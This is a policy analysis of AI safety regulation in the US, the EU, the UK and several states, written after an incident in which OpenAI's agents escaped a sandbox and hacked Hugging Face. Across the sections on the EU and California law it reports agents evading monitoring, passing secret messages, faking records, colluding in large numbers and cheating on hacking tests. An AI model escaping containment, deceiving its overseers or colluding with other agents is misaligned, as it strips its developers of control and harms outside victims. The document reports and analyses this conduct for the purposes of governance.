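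Yet OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits, in a paper published on the day of the order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that compulsory reviews would favour rich companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. That is a fair reason to suspect OpenAI's motives, but it is hard to argue that a mandate would drive away companies that are asking for one. Several bills in Congress would make testing compulsory.

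Trump also says that the government has all the power it needs. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September (The Western Journal, *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social*, 2026). The same day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His order does tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

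The Anthropic episode supports him on one point, since the government did find a way to restrict a model. Criminal law is a weaker example because it applies after the damage is done and may not cover an attack like July's, which no person intended. Existing law also gives no agency general power to test a model before release or inspect the sandbox where a company runs it.

### The "morally binding" accord

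Two weeks after those posts, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of six companies. Under the commitment, each company should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a separate internal team that checks whether the safeguards work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that is told about problems and fixes. When asked whether the commitment was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding."

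The one-page accord has no enforcement mechanism and no stated consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Some signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators, so the promise added little for them.

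The accord marked a shift in the administration's position. Officials had been wary of outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) also reports that the accord includes a statement that "it may make sense to codify" its recommendations later. This left room for a law by the end of September, although Trump had dismissed the danger in the middle of the month.

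### The Cantwell and Rounds letters

The most detailed criticism from Congress was bipartisan. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at a July hearing that federal agencies should lead the testing and that companies should not certify themselves. On 13 October she and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser.

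Senators Cantwell and Rounds pointed out that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* sets out their demands, which include enough money and expert staff for CAISSI. They also want the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models independently, and universities and qualified private evaluators to add to the government's work.

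Two of the senators' requests address gaps in the June order, which concerns the release of models and uses benchmarks that measure hacking ability. The senators want standards for the environments in which companies develop and test models internally, including protection against escapes. They also want tests of whether models evade sandboxes and break rules.

Their call for more outside testers responds to a problem that Chris Painter, the president of METR, described to Congress in September. Painter said that OpenAI controls who can examine its unreleased models, and that nondisclosure agreements limit what evaluators can discuss.

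The second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, focuses on defence. Cantwell and Rounds write that AI found decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use, and that this led governments and companies to take sites offline while they installed fixes. Banks had also told them that AI agents were entering customer accounts, and that the banks sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent the agent. Their other two examples are weaker. They connect a series of data breaches in Japan to AI without explaining what AI did, and they concede that a Chinese model's attempt to contact a server in China does not prove malice.

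They ask the government to spread defensive AI tools to hospitals, banks, utilities and small businesses, and to secure the agents that run those tools. NIST would write standards for sandboxes, access limits and continuous monitoring, and auditors would check whether organisations follow them. A national "grand challenge" would aim to shorten the time between finding a critical flaw and protecting people from it, with NIST measuring progress independently. This overlaps with the clearinghouse's job. Two well-placed senators were still asking for a coordinated national strategy in November, which suggests that the clearinghouse had not yet provided one.

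Neither the November letter nor the June order would require a developer to submit a model for testing. The senators want to give the government more capacity and better standards, and a later law could make those standards binding.

Clayton now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Kupor, one of its vice chairs, has said that the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". The group has 120 days to report to Trump, until about the beginning of February 2027, a month after the new Congress takes office.

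## The European Union's duty to evaluate the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act requires much of what Trump's order leaves voluntary. Any company that sells the most capable models in Europe, wherever it is based, must test them, reduce the dangers it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents.

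### Which models the duty covers

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act describes these as models "with systemic risk" because harm from them could spread across the European market. Comparing abilities is difficult, so the law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations qualifies. Training computation is a crude measure of ability, though American state laws use it too. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

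The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. That will often be before the main training run starts, because companies plan their computing power in advance. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model harmless.

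The duties also apply to models that anyone can download. A Chinese company that offers a powerful open-weight model in Europe has the same obligations as OpenAI, at least in law. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that threshold, and removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less computing power.

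### What developers must do

Article 55 of the Act requires a developer to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

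The article does not specify the tests. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signatories must assess every covered model for four risks. Two bear directly on the July attack. They are cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating the search for software flaws, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other two are weapons of mass destruction and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

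Under the Code, the company sets measurable levels of danger for each risk and decides in advance which levels it will accept. It promises to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. In practice, the company's own rules determine whether the Code stops a release, so a company with lax rules could go ahead until the Commission objected.

The company explains its reasoning to the Commission in a report that includes the test results, how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, and at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant test. At the rates of attempted cheating that AISI found in hacking tests, five random runs would include an attempt only a third to a half of the time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for more samples.

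The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The Code therefore does not require government approval before release, and the regulator might read the full report only after customers have started using the model.

Before releasing a new model, a signatory must involve an outside evaluator in testing it, unless the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules would ease the problem of nondisclosure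 agreements that METR's president raised in Congress, but they do less to give evaluators access to unreleased models.

The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the developer learns of the involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of the model | 5 days |
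| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so the five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 25 July, twelve days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. A quick report helps other potential victims and the regulator, but it would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The Code's rule on near misses had a better chance of helping, because a company must update its risk assessment if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for thinking a model safe. The test run that OpenAI's staff allowed to continue on 27 June, despite a security alert, was a clear near miss.

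The security commitment has quickly become dated. Signatories must guard against threats including an outside group about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Anthropic estimates that one operator using Claude already matched a team of that size in 2025. The commitment also aims mainly to prevent theft of the model or unauthorised access to it, so it does not directly cover an agent that breaks into someone else's computers.

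### Signing the Code, and refusing to

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its own way of complying is adequate, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's one by one. The Commission has warned that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission will mostly check whether they keep their commitments under the Code, and it may reduce a fine for a company that has followed it.

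These incentives are modest, and signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. European technical standards are due to replace the Code, and a company that follows those standards will be legally presumed to comply.

### Does the duty cover a group of agents?

The duties apply to models, and the Safety and Security chapter excludes AI systems, the products built around models. But signatories must take into account the other software a model may work with and the computing power available to it. The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes collusion or conflict between AI models and the ability to run many copies of a model in parallel. Samwald and colleagues published that list a year before 1,200 of OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages.

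However, a developer can consider collusion without testing for it. No commitment in the chapter specifically requires a company to run hundreds of copies of a model together and see whether they organise themselves. The nearest requirement is for state-of-the-art evaluations that include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. That requirement would probably cover tests with many agents if such tests become established. The AI Office could already ask a company that sells teams of agents why it has not run such tests.

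The duty to evaluate is harder to apply to harm that agents from different companies jointly cause, because each company assesses its own model, and two models that look safe alone can do harm together.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to run critical infrastructure, do govern the finished product, including its record-keeping and human oversight. But the EU has postponed these rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU began enforcing the rules for developers of general-purpose models on schedule.

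### Models that never leave the company

The Act is hard to apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI believed its agents were in a sandbox.

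Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' report on the dispute, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares a model's escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

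Four members of the European Parliament also think the current rules leave out testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator of the Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected their reading, saying the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

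Scannell's reading is closer to the law's wording. An escaped model may well affect the market, but that is different from a company supplying the model to customers there. The Commission's reading would also let the Commission act only after an escape, which is late for a rule that should make companies build better sandboxes.

The Commission has a stronger argument in its own guidelines. They treat a model as one model from the start of its main training run until its retirement, and the duty to assess its risks lasts throughout. Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If OpenAI was selling it in Europe, the company's duties also covered Sol's behaviour in internal tests. The guidelines also count everything a company develops from the same main training run as a single model. OpenAI described the research model only as similar in scale to Sol, but if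 the two came from the same run, the duties would cover both.

The guidelines also count an internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Using an unreleased model to run a company's customer service might qualify, but only testing the model's hacking ability probably would not.

The Commission's guidelines state its own view of the Act and do not bind a court. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. A fine over the attack would also be difficult because the attack ended before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The Commission has said that from 2 August 2026 it will fine companies that are not fully compliant, so it may find continuing failures of risk assessment easier to pursue than the events of July.

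### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company that refuses a request or blocks an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

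Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most of the requests therefore concerned transparency and copyright.

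In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews reported that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the summer's break-ins. Both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of July, according to The Financial Express, but the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The topics Virkkunen named match those of the August safety requests, so she may have been referring to those requests and not to new ones.

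Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* overstates the Commission's request for information by calling it an investigation. Such a request comes before formal proceedings, and by mid-October the Commission had announced no finding that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law.

The AI Office has about 125 staff, and The Next Web puts the unit that enforces these rules at 36 people. Benifei thinks that is far too few. The office can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel could matter a good deal, because Euronews reported that the panel's experts fear many incidents go unreported.

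The Commission has had difficulty getting access to new models. OpenAI offered access to one before the Commission's enforcement powers began, while IAPP reported that Anthropic was under continued pressure to do the same with Mythos. Anthropic agreed in June, according to Stan, but American export control orders then delayed the EU's tests. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access, but it has no power over the US government. In a future dispute, a company might have to choose between breaking American law and failing to meet a European demand.

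### Britain's testing by agreement

The United Kingdom has no comparable law. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot demand access or stop a release. It still published results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, months before the EU could test Mythos. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission could not insist on access until August, but it suggests that developers will open their models to testers whose expertise they value, and that a legal duty does not by itself produce quick access.

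AISI depends on developers continuing to cooperate, and could do nothing if one refused or withheld an unreleased model. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first. On 30 November he called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement that includes independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Such an agreement would bind companies only if national parliaments wrote it into law.

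## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the duties that already bind frontier developers come from state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but none sets a test that a model must pass.

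California and New York considered stricter bills before enacting their laws. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, followed it a year later with SB 53, which requires neither. New York's original bill would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState reported. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she signed in March 2026 drops the ban and copies most of California's law. Illinois later included an audit requirement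 in its own legislation.

### Whom the laws cover and what they require

The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliated companies, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

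Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, deals with any danger, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents.

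| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
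| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None in the statute | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large developers face them, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but risks none of these fines. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, far below the EU's ceiling of at least 3%.

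New York's registration resembles a licence, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts in that filing. The developers also pay the office's running costs. The office's power to write rules may matter more, because the office could require more detail without a new statute.

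### The definition of catastrophe

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) evading the control of its developer or user, or (3) with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

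The wording on cyberattacks fits the July attack, in which no person chose the victim, but not the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people picked the targets and approved the break-ins. If hackers directed an AI agent to shut down a power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that its risk assessment never had to consider this, because people supervised the attack. The wording on weapons, by contrast, covers AI that helps a person. California's legislators did have hacking by people in mind. The findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction, but the definition the legislators wrote is narrower.

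A court would have to decide how much supervision is "meaningful". In Anthropic's example from the 2025 campaign, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing hours of the agent's work before approving a break-in. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that this review was too cursory to count.

None of the laws mentions harm by several agents. They would probably cover harm by a group running on one frontier model, because they don't limit how many copies take part. If the agents ran on different models, at least one would have to be a frontier model that contributed materially to the harm. The phrase "single incident" is a bigger obstacle. If thousands of agents cheated 200,000 people out of $10,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could describe it as 200,000 small incidents. The laws also don't specifically require developers to test how agents behave together.

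### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws cover unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act, whose duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its frontier models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also explain how the company reviews a model before using it extensively internally. The research model behind most of the July attack would fall under these rules if its training was large enough.

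Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that has made no assessment would have no summary to send, though it might then be breaking its own framework. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois officials have to agree to it.

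The public does not see these summaries, because all three states exempt them, along with the incident reports, from public-records laws. Developers must publish a separate report, but only when they release a model. California's emergency office will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027.

### Why California did not require a report of the July attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

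- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

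The first three clearly exclude an attack that hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The fourth has no minimum harm, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. The text doesn't support a reading that broad, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not secret messages and faked records. The state would still have had to show that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe, and that the agents were deceiving OpenAI, not just the program that scored them. Both points are arguable, so Snow's answer was reasonable but not the only possible one.

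New York and Illinois copied the same four categories, so their 72-hour deadline would not have helped. California requires companies to disclose many data breaches they suffer, as KQED points out, but does not require similar public disclosure from a developer whose model causes one.

According to Mission Local, Wiener believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He had written both bills and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to say so. Audits might have revealed that OpenAI's best monitoring was not running on its hacking tests, but it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on that finding before July.

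OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 so far. When he sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

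It is also hard to tell whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, seemed to support this at the August hearing when she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

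### Publishing a framework is not passing a test

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own tests and decides what result would be dangerous. If a model does badly on those tests, the law does not prevent its release unless the company has promised to withhold it.

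A large developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework. When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" ability in hacking, SB 53 would have required the company to apply any safeguards its published framework promised at that level, if the model was large enough to be covered.

A company that promises less takes less legal risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, accuses Anthropic of writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from thezvi's newsletter, lists his complaints. Calvin is a critic of the company, but the incentive he describes applies to every developer. A company can also weaken its framework at any time and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so customers could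 learn of the lower standard a month after it took effect.

Hacking benchmarks go out of date within months, as ExploitBench did, so a test written into SB 53 in 2025 would probably be useless by now. That is a good argument for leaving the tests to companies, but a statute could instead tell an agency to choose a test and keep it current, as grid regulators do with security standards.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check on developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes each large developer hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may allow them to be viewed only on its premises and forbid copying.

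In these audits, the statute requires the auditor to report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties and how good its internal controls are, but not to test a model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes them more broadly, as safety audits of frontier models. Even without testing a model, an auditor would have good reason to ask why staff let a test continue after a security alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

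The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but may first remove trade secrets and security details. The attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version. A company can be fined for skipping the audit but not for getting a bad report, though the report could give the attorney general evidence that the company broke its own framework.

### The compute threshold

Nearly everything in these laws depends on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, and many took far fewer (ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier.

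All three statutes count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore be covered, at 1.1 × 10²⁶. This closes a loophole, since reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do. If Kaplan's figures left out that later training, a few more Claude models might exceed the threshold, but those far below it probably would not.

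A developer can train a very large model, keep it in the company, and use its answers to train a smaller one. The statutes do not mention counting the large model's computing power towards the smaller model's total, so on a plain reading only the smaller model's own training counts. The large model would be covered, but customers and attackers would be using the small one.

If even one of Anthropic's models crosses the threshold, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and the laws apply to it. But the framework, the release reports and the incident reports cover only models above the threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but don't require it. So if the model behind an attack like July's had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer would not have to report the attack to the state, however much damage it did. California's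 whistleblower rules, however, protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report dangers from any of its general-purpose models, including those below the threshold.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit the industry's pace by capping pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. His argument was not about state law, but his data illustrate the problem with regulating by inputs. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, had the same loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o1. Computing power is a different measure, but it also fails to capture most of what developers gain from better methods.

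Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, whose requirements also depend on a model's size.

Legislators sensibly chose computing power as the measure, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but nobody knows in advance how well a model will hack. The EU uses the same measure, but its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it. The definitions in the three state laws give no official an equivalent power. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions, but any change would require the legislature to pass an amendment. The department must consider whether outsiders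 can verify who is covered. Kaplan wrote in his post that public estimates of Claude's training had usually been too high, which suggests that they can't.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more of today's models but would run into the same problem as methods improve. A better rule might cover every general-purpose model from a company above the revenue threshold, or any model that reaches a set score on a hacking test, as the federal government's voluntary programme does with its classified benchmarks.

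### Newsom's order and what may follow

In September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. He asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's laws and told agencies to speed up work on two bills he had just signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws help create a supply of qualified outside assessors, but developers covered by SB 53 still have no duty to hire one.

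The recommendations, published on 18 November, would change that. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It would expand incident reporting, require companies to prepare verified plans for containing a model, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

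Testing during training would address the July attack more directly than any law now in force, because most of the agents ran on a model that was never going to reach a release review. The proposals still need to define which models they cover. If California keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, the stronger duties would also not apply to most of the Claude models that Kaplan described.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have already copied SB 53's definitions, including their flaws. But California's legislature has to pass the recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign them. The federal government may intervene first, because the White House has ordered an effort to curb such state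 laws and Congress is considering bills that would override them.

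## Bills for compulsory government testing before release

California, New York and Illinois let AI developers test their own models. Several members of Congress want the federal government to test models before they are released, whether or not the developer agrees. One of the strictest proposals is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. It would have the NSA examine powerful models, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing them to the public.

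### How the American AI Security Act would work

The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The rules would apply to "covered" foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers build into many products. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to such a model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

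The deployment plans matter because a reviewer could not use test scores alone to distinguish two products that share a model but have different safeguards, such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency could extend the review once, by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government did not finish in time, the developer could deploy the model.

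American merger law has a similar waiting period. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and may complete the deal if the agencies do nothing. But the agencies have to persuade a court to stop a merger. Under the procedure MeriTalk describes, the NSA's "recommendations" would hold up a release without a judge's approval, which makes them closer to conditions on a licence.

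The deadline protects developers from an endless review, but it puts the public at risk if the NSA is short of staff. If five companies submitted models in the same month and the agency could finish only three reviews in time, the other two models could legally go on sale unexamined. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the NSA ask a judge for more time when it has found something worrying.

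The rule on modified versions could cause the opposite problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a couple of months after Mythos 5.1. If the Commerce Department counted each such update as a substantial modification and the NSA used all 60 days, a company could spend about as long waiting to release a version as selling it. A developer could shorten the wait by submitting the model during its own final tests. The delays would depend largely on how the department defined "substantial".

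### What the Senate bills would compel

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is the oldest of these proposals. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced it in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. The minimum fine for refusing, or for deploying a system without complying, would be $1 million a day.

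The bill would require developers to take part in testing but sets no pass mark. The Energy Department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommendations for containing them, and the developer could then release the system. The bill sets no time limit for tests and does not explicitly require them to finish before release. The department might argue that "participating" means waiting for the result, in which case a slow test could delay a release indefinitely.

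The sponsors of S. 2938 designed it partly to collect evidence for a later law. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, including possible licensing requirements, and would update it every year. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

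S. 2938 has the same weakness as the state laws, since its threshold would miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The energy secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which is nearly as hard as passing a new law.

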